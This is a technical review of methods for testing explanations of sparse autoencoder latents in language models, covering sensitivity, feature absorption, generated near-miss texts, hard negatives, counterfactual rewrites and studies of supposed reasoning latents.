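The generator borrows short phrases but rarely copies long ones, and its texts are somewhat more alike than the real examples. These comparisons measure only wording, and ten differently worded texts could still all be about the same thing. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, measured variety in meaning with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set contains. Eight texts that Claude Opus 5 wrote from a latent's corpus passages had a median score of 3.4, compared with 2.9 for the latent's eight top corpus passages. Texts that a strong generator models on examples can therefore be at least as varied in meaning as the examples.

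In the generated texts, the word that is supposed to activate the latent often comes too early, which affects the scores. Five or fewer tokens come before it in about 30% of the texts, and it is the first word in 1.5%. Most of these texts still activate the latent, but they fail more often than texts in which the word comes later. Eight latents had an interpretability score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero, and the word's early position may explain three of them. A better prompt could probably fix this.

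### Lower sensitivity in larger autoencoders

Average sensitivity falls as autoencoders get wider. In Gemma Scope, it is between 0.92 and 0.94 at 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 at 1 million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often latents activate and when they changed the cutoff of the second filter. They also found it in all seven types of autoencoder from SAEBench, on both Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M.

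At a fixed width, autoencoders that keep more latents active at once have higher sensitivity. That isn't necessarily an improvement, because a latent that activated on every text would have perfect sensitivity. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) shows, on artificial data where the true features are known in advance, that keeping more latents active raises recall (the share of a feature's occurrences on which its latent activates) but lowers precision (the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is really present). The best type of autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for simple classifiers trained directly on the same data. The test used no explanations or written texts, so flaws in those can't have caused the gap.

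### Hidden cues

People may be unable to tell an inactive text from the examples because they overlooked something the latent responds to. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a latent that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the corpus, an explanation that mentions only "Tom" gets a perfect score. A generator given 15 passages with "Hello Tom" will probably keep the greeting, but it could easily omit a subtler cue, such as a line break or a grammatical construction.

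*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many previously active latents, even when the adjective is compatible with the noun's meaning. A generator asked for variety makes such changes constantly. If one of them removes the activation, the latent may still respond reliably to a narrower concept than the one people see in its examples.

### Feature absorption

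Other gaps come from what *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls feature absorption. A latent appears to track a general concept but stays inactive in certain cases because a more specific latent activates instead.

Chanin and colleagues' main example is a latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that activates on most tokens starting with S. It doesn't activate on "short", although the model can spell that word. A second latent activates on "short" instead, and its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction, contains some of the "starts with S" direction. This component is about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the second latent activates about five times as strongly on "short", so the two latents contribute similar amounts of the "starts with S" direction. When they set the second latent to zero, the model became much worse at identifying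 the first letter of "short". Setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from it.

The penalty on activity during training explains why this happens. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a vector s and "short" by a vector t, which are perpendicular and have length 1. Its activity on the word "short" is then s + t. An autoencoder can rebuild this in two ways:

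- Two latents, one for s and one for t, each with activation 1. If the penalty is the sum of the activations, it is 2.
- One latent that points along s + t, with activation √2. The penalty is about 1.41.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, provided that the "starts with S" latent stays off. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside a second, more general feature, the general feature's latent stayed off whenever the specific feature was present.

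Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a concept divides cleanly between latents. In one autoencoder, for example, one latent activates on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". The lowercase latent can still have perfect sensitivity, because its examples all show lowercase letters and the generator will keep to them. Examples can't reveal absorption this way, because they include only words that activate the latent, and the generator can't infer from "sand", "silver" and "seven" that "short" is an exception.

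Ten texts may also miss the gap. *SAEBench* describes a hypothetical latent that misses an arbitrary 5% of tokens starting with S. If each of ten texts contains one randomly chosen token starting with S, the chance that at least one falls in the gap is 40%. If a text contains several, the latent will probably activate on at least one, so the text will count as a success even if another falls in the gap. Absorption can also be partial, leaving the latent weakly active. Tian and colleagues' test counts weak activation as a success, but a threshold of half the maximum activation would probably count it as a failure.

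Confirming absorption requires finding the latent that represents the concept in place of the main ones. Chanin and colleagues first train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the concept from the model's activity. They then look for tokens that the probe classifies correctly even though all the main latents for the concept are inactive. On each of these tokens, they measure how much every latent contributes to the model's answer. They count a case of absorption if one latent contributes far more than any other and points partly in the probe's direction. The method requires labeled data, which is easy to get for first letters and harder for refund requests. It also undercounts absorption, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents together replace the main ones.

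Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, with more in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active latents. Sensitivity falls under the same two conditions, so absorption could be part of the reason. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the input without the latents outside it. In a toy experiment in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this design avoided absorption. Yet Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls with width in Matryoshka autoencoders too. Either these autoencoders still have some absorption when trained on real language models, or something else also lowers sensitivity.

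### Writing from the latent's direction

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a copy of the subject model, Qwen3.6-27B, to write text from a direction in the model's internal activity, rewarding it when the text produced activity along that direction. For a latent, they used its encoder direction, the row of weights that determines when it activates. They compared this generator, which needs neither an explanation nor example passages, with a language model that saw 16 corpus passages for each latent.

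| Share of 492 latents activated | From 16 passages | From the direction |
|---|---|---|
| By a single text | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| By at least one of eight texts | 95.3% | 88.8% |
| By at least one of eight, rarest quarter of latents | 84.5% | 62.4% |

Activating on at least one of eight texts is a much weaker requirement than high sensitivity. If the texts were independent, a latent that activates on only 20% of suitable texts would meet it 83% of the time. The 95.3% result shows that a generator given examples can write an activating text for nearly every latent, including most of the rare ones that Tian and colleagues had to exclude, but it doesn't show that those latents activate reliably on suitable texts.

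Example passages help most with latents that depend on the layout of a text. The generator that worked from the direction failed on 29% of latents for lists and tables, compared with 3% for the one that worked from passages. Its texts were also less varied, with a median Vendi score of 2.2. When another model wrote explanations from these texts, they were accurate but too narrow. They identified only 38% of new activating passages, compared with 71% for explanations based on corpus passages, which suggests that the texts covered only part of what each latent responds to.

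### Finding natural texts instead

Dataset filtering, which Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson describe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), avoids writing texts altogether. A language model reads a large sample of natural text and rates how relevant a concept is to each passage. The share of highly rated passages on which the latent activates is its sensitivity to the concept. The model only has to recognize the concept, rather than write examples of every form it might take, in realistic proportions.

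They tested the method on latents from Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic had earlier presented as examples of clear concepts. For each of four concepts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 passages of 128 tokens from 0 to 10. Even that many passages included too few about the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows the method's main weakness with rare concepts. The latents for the other three concepts, brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, stayed inactive on most of the relevant passages, even those rated 9 or 10. For example, the brain science latent didn't activate on a passage rated 10 about molecules that stop nerve fibers from growing through scar tissue.

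These results look much worse than the averages of 0.85 and above in Tian and colleagues' study, but the two methods test a latent on different texts. Tian and colleagues use texts that resemble 15 short passages, mostly from the top of the latent's range. Dataset filtering uses every text that fits a phrase such as "neuroscience and related academic research on brains or minds". Because that phrase is an explanation, the results are ambiguous again. The brain science latent may be missing part of its concept, or it may represent something narrower than the phrase. Dataset filtering also took 160,000 ratings per concept, while Tian and colleagues need one query per latent.

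Dataset filtering has the advantage that researchers can check every other latent on the same passages. Turner, Jermyn and Batson found that the latents they started with were among the most responsive 0.1% to 10% for their concepts, but never the most responsive. A different latent, for descriptions of the history of tourist attractions, activated on every passage about attractions that was rated 9 or higher. For brain science, they found a latent that activates very close to the word "brain", often where the original latent is inactive. They suggest that several latents may together represent a broad concept, although they could not account for all the clear instances by combining latents.

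## Writing near-misses that should leave the latent inactive

A latent can activate on every text that fits its explanation and also on many that don't. To find the ones that don't, a tester has to guess what else the latent might respond to. Suppose one hypothesis is that a latent responds to locks in program code, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, and a rival hypothesis is that it responds to the word "lock". A line of code with "lock" in it fits both hypotheses, so the tester can't use it to tell them apart. A sentence about a door lock fits only the rival. The original hypothesis is wrong as it stands if the latent activates on that sentence, and the rival is wrong if the latent stays at zero.

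Whether a text is a near-miss depends on the hypothesis being tested. For example, "won't" fits the hypothesis "contractions ending in 'n't'" but is a near-miss for the narrower hypothesis "can't".

### Kinds of near-miss

The table gives an example of each common kind of near-miss. The sentence about a door comes from Han and colleagues. The others come from the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, in which AI agents write test texts to find the latent that best represents a concept. If a latent stays inactive on one of these texts, the rival in the same row is probably wrong.

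| Kind of near-miss | Hypothesis | Test text | Rival hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word in another sense | Locks in program code | "He turned the lock on the door" | The word "lock" |
| Shared substring | Cats | "Copycat killer" | The letters "cat" |
| Sibling concept | Text in Portuguese | The same passage in Galician | Any closely related language |
| Same topic without the trigger | A patient's symptoms | A hospital's new rules for booking operating rooms | Medicine in general |
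| Same format with other content | A patient's symptoms | A patient history that mentions no symptoms | Clinical notes |
| About the concept without being an instance | Text in Portuguese | "Portuguese grammar was discussed entirely in English" | Mentions of Portuguese |

Sibling concepts work best when they are very close. One candidate latent for Portuguese had an activation of 33.83 on a Portuguese passage and only 7.02 on its Spanish translation, which looks like a fairly clean separation. On the Galician translation, however, it reached 28.92. (Tan and colleagues score a text by averaging its three highest token activations.)

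A latent can also pass one kind of near-miss and fail another. GLM-5.2, an agent searching for a latent that represents clinical symptoms, rejected one candidate that also activated on hospital administration and drug research. It rejected another that activated more strongly on a customer's complaint than on real symptoms. In that text, the customer "complained" about a damaged product, said when the problem had started and rated her dissatisfaction 9 out of 10, much as a patient rates pain. The latent that GLM-5.2 finally chose passed both tests, but its activation reached 70.25 on the history of a married accountant with no symptoms. GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible, but the result suggests that the latent responds to the format of clinical notes. Ma and colleagues test supposed reasoning latents in a similar way, with generated text that has the pattern of wording but contains no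 reasoning.

Texts about a concept exposed a problem with the benchmark's own reference latent for Portuguese. On the benchmark's fixed test set, the latent separated the two groups perfectly, with activations of at least 14.4 on all eight Portuguese sentences and at most 13.0 on the 12 other texts. But an English description of the Portuguese language, written by an agent, reached 33.67, compared with 20.96 for a Portuguese passage in the same test. An agent's French sentence about Brazil reached 45.58. Both texts mention Brazil, and an English text about Portugal that doesn't mention Brazil produced no activation. The latent may therefore respond to Brazil as well as to Portuguese. The fixed test set had too few hard negatives to show this, with only eight, and none of its texts mention Brazil.

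### The "lock" latent

Han and colleagues tested the door sentence on a latent in layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B. Its explanation on Neuronpedia was mentions of ways to coordinate threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time, especially with locks. The latent activated on code containing Python's "RLock", C++'s "mutex" and Java's "synchronized". The last two do the same job as a lock without containing the word, so the latent cannot depend on the word alone. It stayed at its baseline on "He turned the lock on the door" and on ordinary uses of "unlock" and "Sherlock".

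The door sentence rules out the explanation that any use of the word "lock" is enough to activate the latent. "Sherlock" is meant to rule out the explanation that the letters alone are enough, but this evidence is weaker because a language model processes text as tokens. If "Sherlock" is a single token, the model never receives "lock" as a separate piece. Anyone writing a substring test should therefore check how the subject model's tokenizer splits the word.

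Han and colleagues concluded that the latent represents synchronization and locking constructs in code. Neuronpedia's explanation is broader and also covers discussion of those constructs. A door lock fits neither description, so the door sentence can't help distinguish them. An English sentence such as "Both threads were waiting for the same lock" would help distinguish them, because it discusses a programming lock but contains no code. Code unrelated to locks would test the remaining alternative, that the latent responds to program code in general.

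### The "cat" latent

In the cat task, near-misses refuted the hypothesis. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a latent that represents cats in layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B. It compared a promising candidate with the latent that turned out to be the benchmark's reference.

| Text | Candidate | Reference latent |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about a cat asleep on a windowsill | 32.92 | 30.96 |
| "Copycat killer" | 44.00 | 1.27 |
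| "Catalytic converter" | 24.54 | 0.00 |

The two latents activated almost equally on the sentence about a real cat. A test using only texts about cats could easily have favored the candidate, which was the autoencoder's most active latent on that sentence. But the candidate activated even more strongly on "Copycat killer", which has nothing to do with the animal. Opus 5 rejected it, and Tan and colleagues conclude that it detects the letters "cat".

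That conclusion probably goes too far. In the Portuguese task, a latent with the same number in the same layer reached 35.33 on an English text about buying fruit at a market and 39.75 on the Spanish translation. Neither text contains "cat". If this is the same latent, it responds to much more than those three letters and may be active on most text. All the near-misses in the table contain "cat", so they could refute the animal hypothesis but could not show whether the letters mattered. Testing that would have taken only one sentence about an unrelated subject.

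### Where to get inactive texts

Texts that should not activate the latent can come from a corpus or a language model, and the two sources test for different errors.

Testers usually pick corpus passages because the latent is known to be inactive on them. These passages can show that an explanation is too broad. If a judge predicts from the explanation that the latent will activate on one of them, the explanation covers text that it shouldn't. They cannot reveal an unexpected activation, because any text that would produce one has already been excluded. A generated near-miss is chosen because it falls outside the explanation, and its activation is unknown until someone measures it, so it can show that the latent responds to something the explanation leaves out.

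Random passages are the easiest kind of corpus negative. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, a judge must find the one passage among five that doesn't activate the latent. They draw that passage from texts that activate other latents. Those latents don't have to be similar to the one under test, so the passage may still be about something quite different.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much the choice of inactive passages matters. They scored explanations by detection, with one language model as the interpreter and another as the judge. They ran this test with random inactive passages and again with harder ones that activated another latent with a similar decoder direction. Their measure is the AUROC, the chance that the judge ranks an activating passage above an inactive one, so guessing scores 0.5.

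For randomly chosen latents in standard autoencoders, scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 with random passages and from 0.64 to 0.71 with harder ones. The average score across the eight subject models fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when Qwen2.5-32B wrote the explanations, and from 0.76 to 0.68 when Mistral Small did. About a third of the explanations' advantage over guessing therefore came from the random passages being easy.

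Harder passages can also change which autoencoder looks better. With Qwen's explanations, latents from GPT-2 scored 0.75 on random passages and latents from Gemma 2 9B scored 0.83, but both scored 0.68 on harder passages. Delisle and Tan also propose a training method that removes one dominant direction from the model's activity before training the autoencoder. For the 100 most important latents in Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral's explanations, this method raised the score on random passages from 0.59 to 0.70 but barely changed it on harder passages, from 0.625 to 0.621. With Qwen's explanations, the method improved scores on both kinds of passage.

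Some of these harder passages may fit the explanation. For example, a latent explained as "words starting with S" could fail to activate on "short" because of absorption, so a passage containing "short" could be among them. A judge who expects the latent to activate there has read the explanation correctly, and the low score reflects a gap in the latent.

### AxBench's hard negatives

A benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, uses generated near-misses on a large scale. It tests how well latents and other methods detect 500 concepts for each of four model layers, with the concepts taken from Neuronpedia's explanations. GPT-4o mini writes the hard negatives in four steps:

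1. List phrases related to the concept.
2. Keep the ones that have more than one meaning.
3. For each of these, find a meaning that should not activate the concept's latent.
4. Write a text that uses the phrase with that meaning.

For the concept "a customer asks for a refund", the list might include "return" and "charge". The generator could then write about a tennis player's return of serve or a cavalry charge. The recipe is easy to automate, but it yields only near-misses that depend on ambiguous words, so it would not produce the patient history without symptoms or the Galician translation. It also yields fewer texts for concepts associated with few ambiguous words.

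The latents whose Neuronpedia explanations supplied the concepts had an average AUROC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues used labeled training texts to pick the best latent for each concept, the average was 0.917. For many concepts, then, the autoencoder has a latent that separates the texts well, but it isn't the one with the matching explanation. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the low score to the quality of the explanations. Both averages combine hard and ordinary negatives, so they don't show how much of the difficulty came from the near-misses.

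GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contain the concept, while the subject model wrote the ordinary negatives, so the two groups can differ in style as well as content. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. The concepts' vocabulary must explain part of that score, but Wu and colleagues also point to statistical biases in text written by language models. The hard negatives don't have this problem because GPT-4o mini wrote them too.

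### Telling a model what to leave out

Puri and colleagues argue against using generated negatives at all, and instead sample natural sentences from a corpus. They suggest that asking a language model to write text without a concept is like asking it not to think about pink elephants, and that the result will be biased and unnatural.

The objection holds when the prompt names the thing to avoid. A generator told to write to a shop without requesting a refund may well write "I am not asking for a refund". If the latent activates on this sentence, the tester can't tell whether it responds to the word "refund", to the topic of refunds, or to refund requests while ignoring the "not". The generator might also avoid the subject and write something bland, on which almost any latent would be inactive.

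A prompt can describe a near-miss without mentioning what to leave out. The AxBench recipe specifies a particular other meaning of a word, and a tester can likewise request a sentence about a door lock, a Galician translation or a patient history that covers only work and family. These are all ordinary texts that people write. Random sampling can miss cases that matter, such as sentences about seat belts, which a generator could have written in seconds and which would have shown that "belt" was a poor explanation.

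It makes sense to use both corpus text, which suits checking that the latent is usually inactive, and generated text, which suits testing the specific cases that a rival hypothesis suggests. A few neutral texts from the same generator also help show whether the latent responds to the generator's style. Even simple neutral texts can expose a bad candidate. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, one latent that three agents had chosen for Portuguese reached an activation of 4.5 on an English sentence about a warranty, higher than on five of the eight Portuguese sentences.

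Near-misses will still be hard to write for some latents. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have a model write 12 texts that should activate a latent and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. They warn that models are generally worse at writing informative tests for latents that are abstract or depend on context. For example, a passage that is almost sarcastic is much harder to write than one about the wrong kind of lock.

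### Checking that a near-miss is a miss

If a supposed near-miss fits the hypothesis, an activation on it will count against a correct explanation. The best protection is to write down what the hypothesis covers and excludes before generating any texts. In another part of their benchmark, Tan and colleagues give the judge a list for each concept of what counts as strong evidence and what doesn't. For clinical symptoms, a patient's specific complaints count, but hospital operations and medical terms without an account of symptoms do not. For Portuguese, most of the text must be connected, grammatical Portuguese, so names and borrowed words are not enough. A list like this can go into the generator's prompt, and each entry under "doesn't count" can be used as the basis for a near-miss.

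Someone other than the generator should then compare each text with the list, without knowing the activation. A tester who has already seen that "Copycat killer" reached 44.00 may be tempted to decide that copycats are close enough to cats. GLM-5.2's treatment of the accountant's history shows how easily an agent can explain away a result after measuring it.

A language model can do this check, but it needs to be a strong one, because near-misses are written to be close to the concept's boundary. Puri and colleagues compared several models' ratings with GPT-4o's. Llama 3.2 3B's ratings matched GPT-4o's on 77% of the sentences in which the concept was absent, but on only 10% of those in which it was partly present. For the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 89% and 32%. A person should probably read at least the near-misses that activated the latent, since those would overturn the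 hypothesis.

It also helps to check which token the latent activated on. One of Tan and colleagues' hard negatives for Portuguese is an English sentence explaining that "uma" is an article and "não" expresses negation. The reference latent reached 13.0 on it, close to its weakest response to a real Portuguese sentence. An activation on "article" would be surprising if the hypothesis were true, but one on "uma" or "não" would be little evidence against it, since those words are Portuguese.

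### When the wording is too vague

It is often unclear whether a text fits the hypothesis. Puri and colleagues had GPT-4o rate natural sentences against Neuronpedia's explanations, and it found the concept partly present in 24,766 sentences and clearly present in 19,716. They drop the partial cases, which keeps the remaining labels fairly clean but discards more than half of the sentences with any trace of the concept. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando put edge cases in a separate test category, so a tester can examine those results on their own.

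It is often better to split the vague hypothesis into two precise ones and test which one fits the latent. "Text in Portuguese" leaves open whether a bare list of Portuguese words counts. A broad version of the hypothesis could include such lists, which would make the list a matching text, while a narrow version could require connected sentences, which would make it a near-miss. When GPT-5.6 Sol, another agent in the benchmark, tried such a list, the reference latent reached 23.08, slightly more than on the Portuguese passage, so the narrow version is wrong for that latent. A different candidate was inactive on the list, which fits the narrow version, but it was also inactive on an ordinary Portuguese request for a restaurant table, so neither version describes it.

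Some explanations are too vague to write near-misses for. The explanation "important words" has none, for example, because almost any word could be important in some context. No test result could count against such an explanation, so the tester should send it back to the interpreter for a more precise version. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes a filter that instructs a language model to be wary of explanations such as "things", "terms" or "context words", and to accept a list of items only if they share one specific property.

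## Rewriting one passage to change one property

The "lock" latent activated on the code but not on the sentence about a door lock. These texts differ in length, vocabulary and punctuation as well as in the meaning of "lock", and any of these differences could explain the result. A counterfactual rewrite changes one property of a passage and keeps its topic, length and style the same. This removes most of the alternative explanations, so if the activation changes, the edit caused it.

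When a language model rewrites a passage to change one property, it often changes others too, for example by making the passage shorter or more formal. If the latent's activation then changes, these extra edits could be the cause.

### Same meaning or same wording

An edit can change a passage's wording while keeping its meaning, or the reverse. Suppose a latent is explained as "working out an answer" and activates on the first sentence below. The latent might instead be responding to the phrase "First, I need to".

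- Original: "First, I need to take the 4 stickers Jane lost from her 7, which leaves 3."
- Same meaning, new wording: "Jane lost 4 of her 7 stickers, so she must have 3 now."
- New meaning, similar wording: "First, I need to take the 4 stickers Jane lost to her desk before she leaves at 3."

The second sentence has the same calculation without the phrase. The third keeps the phrase and most of the other words but describes an errand.

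| Reworded calculation | Errand in similar words | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | The latent responds to the calculation |
| Inactive | Active | The latent responds to the wording |
| Active | Active | It responds to something all three sentences share, such as small numbers, or it is active on most text |
| Inactive | Inactive | It needs both the wording and the calculation, or each edit removed something else it needs |

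The same two edits on passages about other subjects would show whether the result depends on Jane's stickers.

The tester should also check which token has the highest activation in each version. If the latent activates on "I" in the original and on "must" in the reworded sentence, the two maximums could be equal even though the latent responds to different things. The edit has to come at or before the activating token, since later text can't affect the activation there.

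A tester can also keep the activating token and replace the text around it. EleutherAI suggested doing this with a masked language model, which fills in blanks, to find explanations that depend too much on context.

### Latents that seem to track reasoning

Ma and colleagues used both kinds of edit on latents that earlier methods would have labeled reasoning latents. Researchers usually find such latents by comparing their activations on written reasoning and on ordinary text. But written reasoning contains stock phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider", so this comparison would also select a latent that responds only to those phrases.

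They began with the same kind of comparison. Their reasoning passages came from worked solutions to difficult mathematics problems and from a set of general questions with written reasoning. The ordinary passages came from the Pile. They used 1,000 passages from each source, cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation:

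d = (mean on reasoning − mean on ordinary text) / s

The 100 highest-ranked latents in each setting became the candidates. The main experiments had 14 settings, which paired each of seven layers across three models with two reasoning datasets. The candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across settings. For bell-shaped data, a d of 1 means that a random reasoning passage has a higher activation than a random ordinary one about 76% of the time.

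A candidate counted as a genuine reasoning latent only if it activated reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It also had to stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and its activation had to remain stable when a paraphrase changed the style but kept the logic.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many candidates to fail. They model the subject model's activity on a reasoning passage as

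h = a·v + b·g

Here v is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait". The random vector g spreads over many other directions and represents all the ways of writing the same reasoning. If the autoencoder has one latent per direction and a penalty of strength λ on their activations, the best solution shrinks each component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero. Suppose a and b are both 1, g spreads over 100 directions, and λ/2 is 0.3. The cue's latent then has an activation of 0.7. The other components have a typical size of 0.1, so each one remains nonzero about 0.3% of the time.

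The calculation shows that a sparsity penalty favors whatever stays constant across reasoning passages, but not that the constant part is a word. If the model had a stable direction for reasoning itself, the same calculation would predict that the autoencoder keeps it. Ma and colleagues present the theory only as motivation for their experiments.

### Adding a few tokens to ordinary text

In the first experiment, token injection, they added wording typical of reasoning to passages that contain no reasoning. For each candidate latent, they found the tokens and short sequences with the highest average activation in the reasoning text. They then inserted a few of these into the non-reasoning passages in eight ways, such as at the start, spread throughout, or in place of random words. Three inserted tokens make up about 5% of a 64-token passage.

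The experiment compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without, and classified each latent by the insertion method that had the largest effect on it. Latents with an effect size (d) of at least 0.8 were labeled "token-driven", and those with an effect between 0.2 and 0.8 were labeled partially or weakly token-driven. Across the main settings, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted tokens, and 23% to 66% responded strongly.

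The lower threshold is lenient. At a d of 0.2, a random passage with insertions has a higher activation than a random one without them only about 56% of the time. With 500 passages in each group, chance would rarely produce even that difference, so the effects are real, but many are small. A latent that tracks reasoning could also respond slightly to "therefore" because the word is some evidence of reasoning, so the strongly affected candidates are more convincing.

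The results also vary by model. In two Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% of the candidates responded, but only 1% to 8% responded strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, 83% of the candidates responded with the mathematics dataset and 67% with the general one.

Ma and colleagues compared the altered passages with untouched ones, not with passages that had received three unrelated tokens, so some of the effect could come from the disruption itself. A control with unrelated tokens would have been especially useful in one setting, where inserting tokens at the very start worked best for about 70% of latents.

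They also treated the original and altered passages as independent groups, although each altered passage was paired with its original. Suppose an insertion raises the activation by 10 in every passage, and the standard deviation of activations across passages is 100. Comparing each pair would show the same increase every time, but d would be only 0.1, and the latent would count as unaffected.

### Counterexamples from Gemini 3 Pro

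Of the 1,400 candidates, 364 did not respond clearly to token injection. (Some latents were candidates with both datasets, so there are fewer different latents than candidates.) Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of the 364 from each setting, 248 in total, and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples.

1. Gemini reads the latent's top tokens and some strongly activating reasoning passages, with the activation of each token, and proposes a hypothesis about the pattern that the latent detects.
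2. It writes five texts that contain this pattern but no reasoning. A text counts as an unexpected activation if it exceeds half of the latent's highest activation on the reasoning passages.
3. It also writes five paraphrases of the strongest reasoning passages, keeping their content and changing vocabulary, sentence structure or style. A paraphrase counts as an unexpected silence if its activation is below one tenth of the first threshold, which is 5% of the maximum.
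4. The process repeats for up to ten rounds and stops early once there are at least three counterexamples of each kind.
5. Gemini then writes a final interpretation and decides whether the latent is a genuine reasoning latent.

If a latent's maximum activation is 600, a text without reasoning counts as a counterexample only if its activation exceeds 300, and a paraphrase counts only if its activation is below 30. Activations in between are too weak or ambiguous to count as either.

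In an especially clear case, a latent in Gemma 3 4B responded to the phrase "First, I need to" rather than to the calculation that followed it. The latent activated on the word "I" in calculations that began with the phrase, and just as strongly, at about 677, on everyday text such as "First, I need to wipe the table." It did not activate on a paraphrase beginning "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", although that text also added two marbles and reached the correct total of nine.

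Gemini classified none of the 248 latents as genuine and rejected 236 of them with high confidence. It also rejected all 117 latents that Ma and colleagues tested in Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models. The outcome was the same when they ranked candidates differently.

### How much the zero shows

Valid counterexamples refute the claim that a latent activates on all reasoning and on nothing else, but they don't show how often the claim fails. Gemini can write 50 paraphrases in ten rounds, and needs only three that don't activate the latent to meet the target. If a latent stayed active on 94% of paraphrases, 50 independent attempts would still produce three or more that don't activate it about 58% of the time.

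Most latents failed much faster than that. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 latents, 75% of which finished within two. For a latent that met the target in two rounds, at least three of ten paraphrases and three of ten texts without reasoning succeeded. The hypothesis therefore failed often on texts written to defeat it, but its failure rate on ordinary text could be very different.

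Some of the published counterexamples are also questionable. One latent activated on a passage in which the writer plans an answer about ethics, with phrases such as "I need to consider". The supposed paraphrase, "Ethical risks in AI development are most prominent in the data collection phase", states a conclusion and leaves out the planning. Another latent activated on a writer recalling which areas of AI had attracted attention lately, and its paraphrase states only that generative AI is advancing rapidly. A latent that tracked deliberation should not activate on either rewrite, so the lack of activation is not evidence against that interpretation.

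The texts that should contain no reasoning have a similar problem. In one, the writer is assembling a bookshelf and says "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece", then looks for drilled holes to find out. Many readers would call this practical reasoning. A text in which someone wipes a table because it has crumbs on it is a much better test.

Gemini wrote the hypotheses and the texts, judged whether each paraphrase kept the reasoning, and gave the verdicts, which could introduce confirmation bias. Ma and colleagues report no human check of these labels.

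They also report no positive control, in the main experiments or the appendices. A positive control would be a latent that should pass, such as one known to respond to a meaning across many different wordings. If the procedure rejected that latent too, its rejection of the reasoning latents would mean little. Artificial data with a known reasoning signal could serve the same purpose. Without a positive control, a result of zero could mean that none of the latents track reasoning or that hardly any latent could pass.

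The texts that caused unexpected activations often combine many cues, as the sentence full of Dart terms does. For one latent, Gemini's texts contained "effectively", "comprehensively", "thoroughly" and "accurately", along with "first", "next" and "I". Removing these words one at a time, each a simple paired edit, would have shown which words the activation depended on.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents selected by comparing activations. They don't rule out that some latents respond to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning, or that information about reasoning is spread over many latents. They recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis to test. The study supports that advice well, and some of its individual cases are convincing, but it gives much weaker support for the broader claim that sparse autoencoders contain no reasoning latents.

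### Silence near the cutoff

A latent can become inactive after a paraphrase even when the hypothesis about it is right. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k latents with the highest scores, so a latent can drop out because others now score higher.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often latents that were active on a passage stayed active on its paraphrases, using autoencoders trained on GPT-2. Among fairly rare latents (active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs), the share that stayed active fell from 0.65 at k = 32 to 0.50 at k = 128. The number of latents in the autoencoder made little difference.

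Of the activations closest to the cutoff, 94.1% disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One latent ranked last of the 128 that the autoencoder kept, with a score only 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content, it fell to 155th and became inactive. Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the model's activity over all tokens in a passage before encoding it, so the exact figures may not apply to activations on single tokens.

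A tester can reduce this problem by starting from passages where the latent's activation is well above the cutoff. The paraphrases in the reasoning study start from the passages with the strongest activations, so when a paraphrase fails to activate the latent, the reason is probably seldom that the original was only just above the cutoff.

A latent that stays active on a paraphrase may just be active on a lot of text, so a paraphrase test needs a comparison text. In the GPT-2 experiments with the k = 128 autoencoder, about 69% of active latents stayed active on the passage's own paraphrase, but about 45% were also active on the paraphrase of a different passage.

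### Edits that change too much or too little

A good edit is valid, meaning it makes the intended change, and minimal, meaning it changes nothing else. Language models have trouble making edits that are both.

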